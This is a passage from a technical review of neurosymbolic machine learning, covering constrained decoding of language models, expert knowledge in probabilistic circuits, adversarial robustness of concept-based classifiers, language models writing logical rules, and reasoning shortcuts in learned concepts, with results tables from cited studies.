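| All positions, scene 1 | −2.91 | −2.93 | 1.2% |
| All positions, scene 2 | −3.26 | −3.30 | 0.6% |
| Future positions, scene 1 | −2.64 | −2.08 | 21% |
| Future positions, scene 2 | −2.39 | −2.09 | 15% |

PAL assigns no probability to forbidden areas. When the task was to model all positions together, this made its predictions safer but not more accurate. The mixture was trained on enough data to learn roughly where people walk, so it already assigned little probability to forbidden areas.

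PAL was also more accurate at predicting where someone would go next. Kurscheidt and colleagues attribute this to the map being more useful when there is less data for each prediction. Part of the gain comes directly from enforcing the rule. If the mixture wasted 21% of its probability for every path in scene 1, removing that share and rescaling the rest would close about 0.24 of the 0.56 gap in scores. The actual improvement would be somewhat larger because the wasted share varies and reaches 70% for some paths. The rest of the gap probably comes from the shape of PAL's density and from training with the map in place.

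### Steering a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual way to enforce a formatting rule is to block every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. This *masking* leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, even if some of them make the rule very hard to satisfy.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. Only 1% of likely continuations after A would satisfy the rule, but half of those after B would. Masking allows both tokens, so A remains more likely. Conditioning on the rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that its continuation will satisfy the rule, which gives 0.009 for A and 0.05 for B. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 0.85.

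Calculating the chance of success exactly would require adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of continuations. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, estimate it with a system called Ctrl-G, which works in three steps:

1. Sample texts from the language model and use them to train a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler model in which a hidden state changes with each token and determines which tokens are likely. It is a kind of probabilistic circuit.
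2. Write the rule as a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads the text token by token, moves between a limited number of states and accepts the text if it ends in a permitted state.
3. Work backwards from the last token to calculate the chance of success for every pair of hidden state and automaton state, and store the results in a table to use while writing.

The guarantee holds even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly, though a poor imitation makes the writing worse. Once a text can no longer satisfy the rule within the length limit, the automaton makes the text's chance of success exactly zero.

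In 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate short passages added to stories. Some passages had to contain given phrases or have a certain length. Ctrl-G, using a language model with seven billion parameters, always followed these rules, while GPT-4 followed them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Ctrl-G scored lower than GPT-4 on continuations (4.08 against 4.40) but higher on insertions (3.67 against 3.44).

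Zhang and colleagues also tried Ctrl-G on 293 school maths problems where the language model had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Forcing the model to mention every number raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%. Most answers were still wrong because the model could mention a number without using it correctly.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) compared Ctrl-G with newer methods on 500 more complicated rules. Ctrl-G requires an automaton with exactly one next state for each token, which can become huge. For a rule like "the tenth token from the end must be a keyword", the size doubles with each extra position. Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, keeps the automaton small by allowing several possible next states. It estimates the chance of success by sampling, with a guaranteed error limit. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the texts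 from 1 to 4.

| Method | Rules satisfied | Quality of successful texts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 61.2% | 2.93 | 1.9 s |
| Gemma-4-E2B, instructions only | 45.4% | 2.70 | 1.0 s |
| Gemma-4-E2B, masking | 100% | 1.84 | 2.5 s |
| Gemma-4-E2B, Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 2.71 | 155.6 s |
| Gemma-4-E2B, NFA-LM | 100% | 2.48 | 28.5 s |

Masking satisfied every rule but produced the worst texts. In one case, it wrote a normal sentence, repeated the word "end" dozens of times and then added the words the rule required. NFA-LM satisfied the same rule with an ordinary sentence.

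The quality scores are hard to compare because they cover only the texts that satisfied the rule, and each method succeeded on a different set of rules. Ctrl-G may have scored higher than NFA-LM because it mostly failed on the larger rules, so its average covers easier ones. This seems likelier than Sun and Meel's suggestion that Ctrl-G scored higher because it calculates the chance of success exactly, since NFA-LM's largest measured error was only about 0.3%, which seems too small to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores may also be inflated because it rated its own texts.

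Another way to improve the writing is to make the hidden Markov model more sensitive to context. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, found that a standard hidden Markov model predicts almost the same next words whether a text mentions a fired coach or a fired employee. They used the language model's internal representation of the text to set the hidden state. Both versions always included the required keywords, but the new one raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with sentences written by people, from 0.290 to 0.321. Generation was only 14% slower than with the language model alone.

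The same technique can steer text towards qualities that have no exact definition, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) proposed, but it can't guarantee them. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. The ordinary hidden Markov model had already reduced it to 0.016, so the extra context made almost no difference to toxicity.

Text written for software often has to be a valid command as well as the right one. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model write function calls, such as a request for the weather in New York. Masking produced valid calls 95.4% of the time and failed when the model ran out of space before finishing. Their method, which considers the remaining length and uses a hidden Markov model, always produced valid calls. Accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 71.6%,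 since a valid call can still name the wrong city.

Those figures come from keeping 16 partial texts at once and repeatedly copying the more promising ones. With a single text, guidance can reduce accuracy. On database queries, accuracy fell from 59.8% with masking to 56.2% with the hidden Markov model. With eight texts, the hidden Markov model reached 69.1%, but a simple mask that took the remaining length into account reached 69.0%. Generation with that mask took 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 3 to 10 times as long with the hidden Markov model, depending on its size.

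### Obeying the rules on unfamiliar data

A guarantee holds for every input, even one unlike the training data. A traffic light detector with a guaranteed layer would never report red and green together, even when shown a photograph of a bedroom. Perfect rule satisfaction on shifted data is therefore no evidence that the system recognises anything correctly. The experiments with paths, sushi, ontologies and drone footage can't show whether these systems recognise shifted data correctly either, because their training and test data came from the same sources.

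Language models that aren't guaranteed to follow rules break them more often when the task looks less familiar. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) asked four models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, to write short sequences of correctly nested brackets. All four did worse when the researchers replaced common pairs, such as round and square brackets, with less common ones, although the rule was the same. The paper extends circuit guidance to nested structures like these, which also occur in programming languages. Its calculation takes polynomial time, while converting such a rule into an ordinary finite automaton can take exponentially many states.

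In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured text quality under a structural shift by having models fill in missing parts of short stories. The comparison model had trained on stories with about 15% of the text missing, while Ctrl-G's language model had no training on this task. With 13% missing, their BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 85.4 for Ctrl-G and 85.2 for the comparison model. With 40% missing, Ctrl-G led by 57.2 to 53.8, though some of this lead might disappear if the comparison model trained on stories with varying amounts of missing text. Ctrl-G kept all the given text in the right order at both levels, but its score still fell by 28 points, partly because it was given less of the original text.

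## Deciding how much knowledge to supply

The rules in the earlier experiments were nearly all correct, and someone who understood the task wrote them. Such rules are easy to write for addition and Sudoku. But doctors may know only that the risk of a disease rises with age, and a false rule can do more harm than no rule. The designer therefore has to decide how much knowledge to supply and how strictly the system should follow it.

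| What a person supplies | What the learner still has to find | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A complete program, such as the rule for addition | How to recognise the concepts | Answers are wrong even when the concepts are right |
| Partial constraints, such as "no repeated digit in a row" | The concepts, and whatever the constraints leave open | Correct answers become impossible, or less likely if the constraint is only a penalty |
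| Qualitative statements, such as "risk rises with age" | All the actual probabilities | The probabilities move in the wrong direction |
| Named concepts only, such as colour and shape | How to recognise the concepts and how they determine the answer | The answer depends on something that no concept covers |
| A description in words, which a language model turns into rules | The same as with rules written by hand | The same as with rules written by hand, but the error is easier to miss |

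Some systems need even less. Liu and colleagues, for example, learn the rules together with the network.

### Why correct knowledge helps most when data are scarce

According to Marra and colleagues, constraints help because they shrink the *hypothesis space*, the set of functions the learner can choose from. With fewer candidates, the learner is less likely to choose a wrong one because of accidents in the training data. More data reduce the error from such accidents, called *variance*, but not the error from wrong assumptions, called *bias*.

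Suppose two clinics each want to estimate what share of their patients have diabetes, and an expert says the share is the same at both. The clinics pool their data if they use this advice; otherwise, each uses only its own. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, first if the expert is right and the share is 10% at both clinics, then if the expert is wrong and the shares are 8% and 12%.

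| Patients per clinic | Separate estimates | Pooled, expert right | Pooled, expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 112 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 2.0 |

Correct advice lowers the error by two percentage points with 20 patients and by almost nothing with 100,000. Richards and colleagues found a similar pattern on sums of three digits, where the rule helped enormously with 5% of the data but very little with the full dataset. False advice also helps with 20 patients, because the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds. Beyond 112 patients it does harm, and the error never falls below two percentage points. A test on a small dataset can therefore make a false rule look useful.

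A false hard rule sets a similar limit on accuracy. Suppose a traffic light detector can only give outputs in which exactly one lamp is lit. British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. If 3% of the images show this stage, the detector will get at least those images wrong, however many images it trained on. Similarly, an addition program that drops the tens digit would give the wrong sum for 45 of the 100 digit pairs, even if the network read every digit correctly.

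Training can expose such a mistake. If a label breaks the rule, the system gives it probability zero and the loss becomes infinite, unless the software caps it. But if the training images never show red and amber together, training won't reveal the mistake. An imperfect program can also reward the network for learning the wrong concepts, which is harder to notice.

### Telling a circuit about trends

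Experts often know which way a relationship goes without knowing any exact numbers. Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, use such knowledge to train a probabilistic circuit that models the data. The knowledge changes the circuit's own weights, so there is no separate rule circuit. Their main example is diabetes during pregnancy, and the framework accepts several kinds of statement:

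- A *generalisation constraint* says that two data points have the same probability. If an image is stored as a list of dark pixels, for instance, the order of the list should not matter.
- A *monotonic influence statement* says that one variable tends to rise or fall with another, such as the risk of diabetes with age.
- A *context-specific independence* relation says that two variables are unrelated in certain cases. Body mass index might be independent of age, but only among patients with diabetes.

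Other statements can express a preference about errors, for example that the circuit should never give someone known to be ill a high probability of being healthy.

All of these are equations or inequalities between probabilities that a circuit can compute exactly, so the computer can measure how badly the circuit violates them. Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

L(θ) − λ × ζ(θ)

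Here L is the log-likelihood of the data, ζ is the total violation and λ is its weight. The violation is the absolute difference between the two sides for an equation, and the square of the shortfall plus a small safety margin, added before squaring, for an inequality. Suppose a circuit trained on a few patients gives a 25-year-old a 0.90 probability of not having diabetes and a 40-year-old 0.93. The second value should be lower, but it is 0.03 higher. With a margin of 0.01, the violation is 0.04², or 0.0016.

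A violation this small would hardly affect training if λ stayed at 1, so λ increases during training. Training starts from the solution for the data alone, with λ at 1, and multiplies λ by a fixed factor after each round until the violation disappears or a set number of rounds is reached. Karanam and colleagues prove that this converges to the best permitted solution under certain conditions. One condition is that the circuit is deterministic, which is generally not true of RatSPN and EinsumNet, the two types of circuit in their experiments.

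The table compares log-likelihoods on test data for circuits trained with and without the extra knowledge. Higher (less negative) values are better. The scales differ between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Knowledge | Circuit | Data alone | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a helix | The shape repeats with every turn | EinsumNet | −5.1 | −2.7 |
| Even digits as sets of pixels | Order does not matter | EinsumNet | −666.2 | −561.9 |
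| Odd digits as sets of pixels | Order does not matter | EinsumNet | −683.7 | −555.1 |
| All digits as sets of pixels | Order does not matter | EinsumNet | −600.8 | −566.7 |
| Heart disease | Monotonic influences | RatSPN | −931.7 | −739.8 |
| Diabetes in pregnancy | Monotonic influences | RatSPN | −14,573.9 | −7,288.2 |

In the helix experiment, the circuits trained on one turn of the helix and had to model two. Those without the constraint received the constraint's points as extra training data, but still did worse. The gain therefore came from the constraint that certain points are equally probable, and not just from the extra points.

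On the digits, the constraint improved the score by 104 when the circuit had only the even digits, by 129 when it had only the odd digits, and by 34 when it had all of them. The smaller gain on the full dataset fits the bias-variance account, although that dataset also contains more kinds of digit. Adding a second kind of knowledge can improve the score further. On artificial data about earthquakes and burglar alarms, one independence relation raised the score from −272.0 to −137.7, and adding a monotonic influence raised it to −106.1.

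Part of the gain may come from weak baselines. On the smaller digit sets, the circuits without knowledge overfitted, with validation scores falling while training scores kept rising. Stopping their training earlier would have narrowed the gap. For the patient records, a higher log-likelihood means that the circuit models the records better, but the experiments didn't measure whether it diagnoses diabetes more accurately.

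To test the effect of bad advice, Karanam and colleagues replaced some of the data points in the constraint for even digits with random ones. The score barely changed with up to 40% noise. This suggests the circuit can tolerate careless mistakes, but random errors partly cancel out, whereas an expert who wrongly believed that exercise raises the risk of diabetes would bias the circuit in the same direction every time.

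The training schedule could make such a belief more harmful, because λ keeps growing as long as the circuit violates the expert's statement. This gradually turns soft advice into something close to a hard rule. If λ were fixed, each additional patient would add to L but not to ζ, so enough data would eventually outweigh the advice. In a separate test, a weight of about 1 worked best, and very large weights overpowered the data. A designer who doubts the expert should probably stop the schedule early.

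### Naming the concepts and learning the rest

A person can also supply only the names of the concepts, with labelled examples, and let the system learn how they determine the answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this with a network that recognises concepts such as colour and shape and a circuit that relates them to a class such as "no entry". The system computes

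P(class | image) = the sum of P(class | concepts) × P(concepts | image) over all combinations of concepts

The circuit provides the first factor and the network the second. The circuit has two versions. One learns its structure from data by separating variables that look independent and grouping similar examples. The other is compiled from weighted rules. For example, "red, circle, slash and no entry" becomes one product node, and its weight is the share of training examples in which that combination occurs.

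Chen and colleagues call the second version "knowledge-injected", but they prove that it exactly reproduces the frequencies in the training data. It is in effect a table of the combinations seen in training, so it doesn't test what an expert's independent knowledge would add.

They compared both versions with an ordinary network trained end to end and a standard *concept bottleneck model*, which uses a simple linear formula to predict the class from the concepts. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

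| Task | End-to-end network | Linear concept bottleneck | Learned circuit | Circuit from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | 99.06% | 98.61% | 99.17% | 99.19% |
| Traffic signs | 99.94% | 99.81% | 99.89% | 99.94% |
| Faces, 127 groups | 37.0% | 16.6% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| Animals, 50 species | 93.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |

The circuits beat the linear formula on all four tasks, except that the circuit built from rules did not beat it on the animal task. Their lead over the end-to-end network on the two easy tasks means little. On traffic signs, the exact difference is 0.005 percentage points, less than one image in a test set of roughly 3,900. On addition, the concept network was trained on labels for the individual digits, so the small advantage may come from those extra labels.

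The two harder tasks produce errors for different reasons. In the face task, the researchers defined each group by a combination of concepts, so predicting every concept correctly would identify the right group, and most errors must come from misreading the faces. One concept is whether a person is attractive, which no network can read reliably. In the animal task, the concepts cover colour, surface, body and limbs. Two species can share all of these, but an end-to-end network can use anything in the picture to tell them apart.

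Treating past examples as a complete set of rules can greatly reduce accuracy, as the results on animals show. Before the final stage, in which the network and circuit train together, the circuit built from rules classified only 23.5% of animals correctly, compared with 68.5% for the learned circuit. This is probably because animals can have a huge number of concept combinations. If the network predicts one that never occurred in training, the rules have no class for it, whereas a learned circuit can generalise from similar combinations. The average probability that the two circuits gave the test data differed by less than 1%, which barely indicated the problem because common combinations dominate the average.

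Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the total error:

total error ≤ the sum of the errors for each concept + 2 × the circuit's error

Each error is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and true distributions, the largest amount by which they disagree about the probability of any event. If three concepts each have an error of 0.01 and the circuit has an error of 0.02, the total error is at most 0.07. A designer can use this limit to decide which part to improve, but it holds only if the independence assumption is true and the concepts contain everything needed to determine the class. On traffic signs, leaving out the colour or shape concept reduced accuracy only slightly, while leaving out the symbol or text concept reduced it sharply. Speed limit signs, for instance, differ only in the number.

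Labelling the concepts also takes work. Marra and colleagues describe *label-free* concept bottlenecks, which use pretrained language and vision models to find the concepts. The designer then only has to name the concepts, but the system may inherit the pretrained models' errors about what those names mean.

### Whether the circuit protects against attacks

An *adversarial attack* makes small, carefully chosen changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. Chen and Zhao (2025) prove in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that an attack can't change the class probabilities more than it changes the concept probabilities. Any fixed table of class probabilities has this property, because passing two distributions through it can't move them further apart, so a correct set of rules would have it too.

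Chen and Zhao repair some of the damage by using the fact that many concept combinations never occur. Suppose the only possible sets of three digits are 0-0-0 and 2-2-2, and an attack makes the network predict 2-0-0. An ordinary learned circuit has no training examples of this combination, so its prediction is unreliable. Their version, RNPC, treats it as 0-0-0, which differs by only one digit. If the combinations for different classes always differ in at least *d* concepts, RNPC can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 wrongly predicted concepts, rounded down.

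In one test, the models had to add five digits shown in images, and the researchers allowed only combinations that differed from those of every other class in all five places. Without an attack, both the ordinary version and RNPC were right more than 99% of the time. When an attack on one digit could change each pixel by up to 0.11, the ordinary version's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. The advantage shrank when an attack targeted more digits than RNPC could correct.

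In normal MNIST addition, changing one digit always changes the sum, so *d* is 1 and RNPC can't correct anything. The improvement therefore depends on a restriction the researchers added to the task. A circuit with a hard rule against unseen combinations would also have to choose between 0-0-0 and 2-2-2, so part of the ordinary version's weakness may come from its guesses.

RNPC gained little on traffic signs. Diamond-shaped signs in that dataset are always white, so the network had probably learned to use shape to recognise colour, and an attack on one concept also affected others. Training on attacked images reduced this effect. Robustness also has to be measured together with accuracy. In another test, RNPC was set to tolerate errors in all five digits and gave the same answer with and without an attack, but only because it ignored the image, and it was right just 29.9% of the time.

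### Letting a language model write the rules

If no expert is available to write the rules, a language model can try to translate a description in ordinary words. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested this in October 2026 on 18 tasks, including Sudoku, driving and chest X-rays. The process has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the rule and a list of the variables with their meanings.
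2. It writes the rule as a logical formula or as Python code that generates one.
3. If the result has a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. A compiler turns the formula into a circuit, which then forms part of a layer that guarantees outputs obey it.

The researchers check a formula by counting the possible worlds that both it and an expert's formula permit. In their example, a green light and a clear road imply that the car moves forward. Only one of the eight possible worlds breaks this rule, where the light is green and the road is clear but the car stays put. Suppose the language model reverses the implication and writes that moving forward implies a green light and a clear road. This formula permits five worlds, four of which are correct. Its *precision* is 4/5, and its *recall* is 4/7 because it permits only four of the seven correct worlds. The *F1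 score*, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67. The mistake is easy to make, since the paper itself paraphrases the original formula as saying that the car "can" move forward, when the formula requires it to.

The best of 11 models, gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 score of 0.79 across all formats and prompts when given detailed descriptions. It reached 0.98 with its best settings, but the researchers chose those settings using the same tasks. Models generally did better when they wrote Python than when they wrote the formula directly in the format logic solvers use. On a separate set of scheduling problems and puzzles with far more variables, gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.32. The study covered open-weight models with at most 117 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

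With detailed descriptions and Python output, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the expert's. Two smaller models produced usable formulas for 12 and 11 tasks, nearly all of them exactly equivalent. Systems using these formulas had an average F1 score less than 0.03 below that of systems using the expert's rules.

Vaguer descriptions led to more false rules. With these descriptions, only 9 of gpt-oss-120b's 16 usable formulas were exact, and its average loss grew to 0.12. The next table shows the effects of different kinds of mistake on some of these tasks. The third column compares how many worlds the generated and expert formulas permit.

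| Task and language model | Mistake in the formula | Permitted worlds, relative to expert | Change in F1 of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, gpt-oss-120b | Too strict | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Coloured shapes, Olmo 3 32B | Too strict | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| Chest X-rays, gpt-oss-120b | Too strict | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, gpt-oss-120b | Too strict in places, too permissive in others | 3.38 | −0.55 |
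| CIFAR-10 photographs, Olmo 3 32B | Too permissive | 19.25 | −0.07 |
| Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b | Too permissive | 1.75 | −0.03 |
| Sudoku, gpt-oss-120b | None | 1.00 | −0.36 |

Formulas whose only error was being too permissive did little harm, even when they permitted 19 times as many worlds as they should. On CIFAR-10, exactly correct formulas written by language models also came with a loss of 0.06 to 0.07, so the extra worlds seem to have had almost no effect. The network could learn from the data to avoid these worlds, but it could not learn to predict a world that a strict formula had excluded, which caused the error floor in the traffic light example. On the X-rays, a formula that excluded only 6% of the correct worlds was followed by a loss of 0.27.

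The Sudoku result suggests that a formula's meaning does not explain every loss. F1 fell by 0.36 even though the formula was equivalent to the expert's. With a detailed description, F1 fell by only 0.02 using another equivalent formula. Equivalent formulas can compile into different circuits, which may be easier or harder to train, and the runs may also have differed in other ways. Whatever caused the Sudoku loss could also have caused some of the losses after strict formulas.

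Counting shared worlds requires an expert's formula, which someone who relies on a language model lacks. Such a user can still run the generated rule on labelled examples and look for correct labels that it forbids. This would catch many rules that are too strict but would miss those that are too permissive, which did much less harm in these experiments.

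## Checking that learned concepts mean what the rules assume

A system that learns to add the digits 0, 1 and 2 can get every training answer right even if its network misreads the digits. Suppose its training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 0 with a 2 and a 1 with a 1, which both sum to 2. Reading every digit correctly fits these data, but so does reading every 0 as a 2 and every 2 as a 0, because 2 + 0 is also 2.

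On a new pair, a 0 and a 1, the second reading (2, 1, 0) gives 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 1. More training on the same two kinds of pair would never expose this mistake. Adding pairs of 0s with the sum 0 would, because the second reading predicts 4 for them.

These are the only two readings if different digits must get different labels. Otherwise there is a third, (1, 1, 1), where the network labels every digit 1 and always outputs 2. Both wrong readings are reasoning shortcuts because they assign the wrong meanings to concepts but give the right answers on the training data.

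*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies both as red lights always leads to the right decision, even though it misclassifies pedestrians. If an emergency vehicle then reuses the network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights when no pedestrian is in the way, it may drive on while someone is crossing, because the network classifies that person as a red light.

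Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. In the addition example, the pair of 0s improves coverage, and requiring the network to give different digits different labels restricts the functions it can learn.

### What rsbench measures

Answer accuracy can't reveal a shortcut if the test data come from the same source as the training data, so the concepts need checking too. rsbench, a benchmark suite from 2024, includes the correct concepts for tasks such as digit arithmetic, puzzles with coloured shapes, and driving. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use its accuracy and F1 scores for both answers and concepts. Their concept F1 averages over concepts with equal weight, however rare they are. Another score, *concept collapse*, rises as the network merges different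 concepts.

The table applies these ideas to the three readings above, for the case where all digits are equally common. Collapse here is the share of digits the network never reports.

| Reading of 0, 1 and 2 | Right answers, training pairs | Right answers, all nine pairs | Right digits | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
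| (1, 1, 1) | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

High answer accuracy with low concept accuracy indicates a shortcut, and the collapse score helps identify which kind. If the network has only mixed up the digits' names, collapse is low, and a few labelled images may be enough to rename its outputs. If it has merged several digits into one, renaming can't separate them, and the network needs more training.

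In MNIST-EvenOdd, one of the rsbench tasks, a network can get every training sum right while misreading every digit. The training data contain only eight combinations of digits: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. All eight sums come out right if the network reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7. It then uses only three of the ten labels, which gives a collapse of 0.7. DeepProbLog did something similar in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, with a concept accuracy of 8%, a concept F1 of 4% and a collapse of 0.67.

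### When the answers determine the concepts

He and Li express the question of whether a network can learn the right concepts as a *derived constraint satisfaction problem*. The problem has one variable for each group of inputs that show the same thing, such as all images of a 0. Each variable must take one of the concepts as its value, and each training example adds a condition. In our example, the conditions are V0 + V2 = 2 and V1 + V1 = 2. He and Li prove that a task is learnable if the problem has exactly one solution and unlearnable if it has more.

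The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The network gives two inputs the same label exactly when they show the same concept.
- The puzzle has at least one solution, so the rules don't contradict the data.
- The number of possible combinations of concepts, |B|, is finite.
- Each of these combinations turns up with at least some probability κ.

If the solution is unique, the concept error stays below ε once the number of training examples N satisfies

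N > (1/κ) × ln(|B|/ε)

Ordinary MNIST addition has 100 pairs of digits. If they are equally common, κ is 0.01, and an error below 1% requires about 921 sums. The formula can also be written as |B| × e^(−κN) < ε. The left side is an upper limit on the chance that some combination never appears in N examples, so meeting the condition makes it likely that the training data include every combination.

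The figure of 921 sums depends heavily on the first assumption. A real network has to learn which images belong together, so it may need far more sums, as DeepProbLog did.

If the puzzle has several solutions, more data of the same kind won't help. He and Li show that, with unlimited data, the average error over the remaining solutions is at most *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of variables whose value differs between solutions and *L* is the number of concepts. In our example, the solutions differ on 0 and 2 but not on 1, so the limit is 2/3. A network that learned (2, 1, 0) would reach this limit, and one that learned (0, 1, 2) would make no errors, so the average is 1/3. The calculation treats all concepts as equally common. If 90% of the images showed a 0 or a 2, a network that learned (2, 1, 0) would misread 90% of all the images.

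A second task that uses the same concepts can remove the ambiguity. He and Li tried this with modular addition, where the label is only the remainder when the sum is divided by a given number. Remainders for 2, 3 or 4 alone leave all ten digits uncertain. Remainders for 2 and 3 together still let a network swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9, so only 4 and 5 are certain. Remainders for 3 and 4 together leave a single solution, and the network learned the digits in the experiments.

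### Testing a rule set before training

A designer can look for shortcuts before training anything. In April 2026, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, published a method that does this with an answer set solver like the one in NeurASP:

1. List the network's outputs and the concepts they could stand for.
2. Add the rules and examples as constraints, and check that the intended reading satisfies them.
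3. Exclude the intended reading and ask the solver for another one.
4. If there is none, the constraints admit no shortcut. Otherwise, the solver returns the shortcuts it found.

A check that only swaps pairs of concepts can miss other mislabellings that satisfy the rules. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each digit is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but mislabelling the images as (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1) satisfies it.

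When the method finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, fixes its meaning by hand and searches again. The table shows the results on eight rsbench tasks. The solver stopped at 10,000 readings, and each search took about half a second or less.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Meanings fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
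| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes with objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

In MNIST-EvenOdd, once we choose a reading for 6, the sums determine the readings of the other even digits, and six choices keep all of them between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six possibilities, which makes 36 readings of the full set of digits, one of them correct. The only one-to-one shortcut shifts every digit by five, so 0 becomes 5, 1 becomes 6, and 5 becomes 0.

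The one-to-one column can understate the number of shortcuts. It suggests that MNIST-EvenOdd has almost none, but DeepProbLog's collapse of 0.67 shows that networks do merge digits. A designer should therefore use the count for all readings unless something in the training prevents merging.

The repair had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts on BDD-OIA and all eight on the coloured shapes, so the rules didn't help identify any of the concepts there, at least with the constraints in this test. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each of the four larger tasks, and the full training data could rule out many of the shortcuts. The repair procedure also doesn't look for the smallest set of fixes, because finding it is NP-hard.

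Labelling individual concepts can resolve the remaining ambiguity. With *r* concepts and *k* shortcuts, a designer who chooses the labels well needs at least log(*k* + 1) / log(*r*) of them, rounded up, and at most the number of concepts whose meaning is in doubt. In one example with four digits and eight possible readings, two labels were enough.

### The dispute over independence

Nothing in our original training data favours (0, 1, 2) over (2, 1, 0), so a system should treat them as equally likely. For images of a 0 and a 2, it should give "0 and 2" and "2 and 0" a probability of 0.5 each. The independence assumption makes this impossible. Each image would have to be a 0 or a 2 with equal probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives 0.25 to each of four pairs, including two 0s and two 2s. The probability that the sum is 2 would then be only 0.5. Training pushes this probability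 towards 1, which the model can reach only by giving all the probability to one reading.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that common losses make networks that assume concepts are independent overconfident. They also proved that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another, which makes training harder.

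*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* disputed this in April 2025. It argues that the 2024 analysis used a truncated loss, which included examples that satisfy the rule but left out those that break it. In its experiments, two MNIST images represented lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the label recorded whether at most one lamp was on. When the loss included both kinds of example, the network with independent concepts showed no bias towards one solution.

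van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the lamp task has no shortcut for such a network. The label "rule broken" means that both images show a 1, so the network can learn to recognise 1s, and whatever remains is a 0. They compared this task with XOR, where the label records only whether two digits differ. Swapping all 0s and 1s leaves every XOR label unchanged. All 20 networks with independent concepts learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them had swapped the digits.

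They also tested two models that allow dependence between the digits. The joint model gives a probability to each pair of digits, and the autoregressive model predicts the first digit and then uses it to predict the second. In addition to the ordinary loss, they used one that rewards spreading probability evenly over all pairs that fit the answer. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, here in percentage points. All models in the table got at least 99.7% of the answers right.

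| Model and loss | Lamps, concepts right | Lamps, calibration error | XOR, concepts right | XOR, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, spreading | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |
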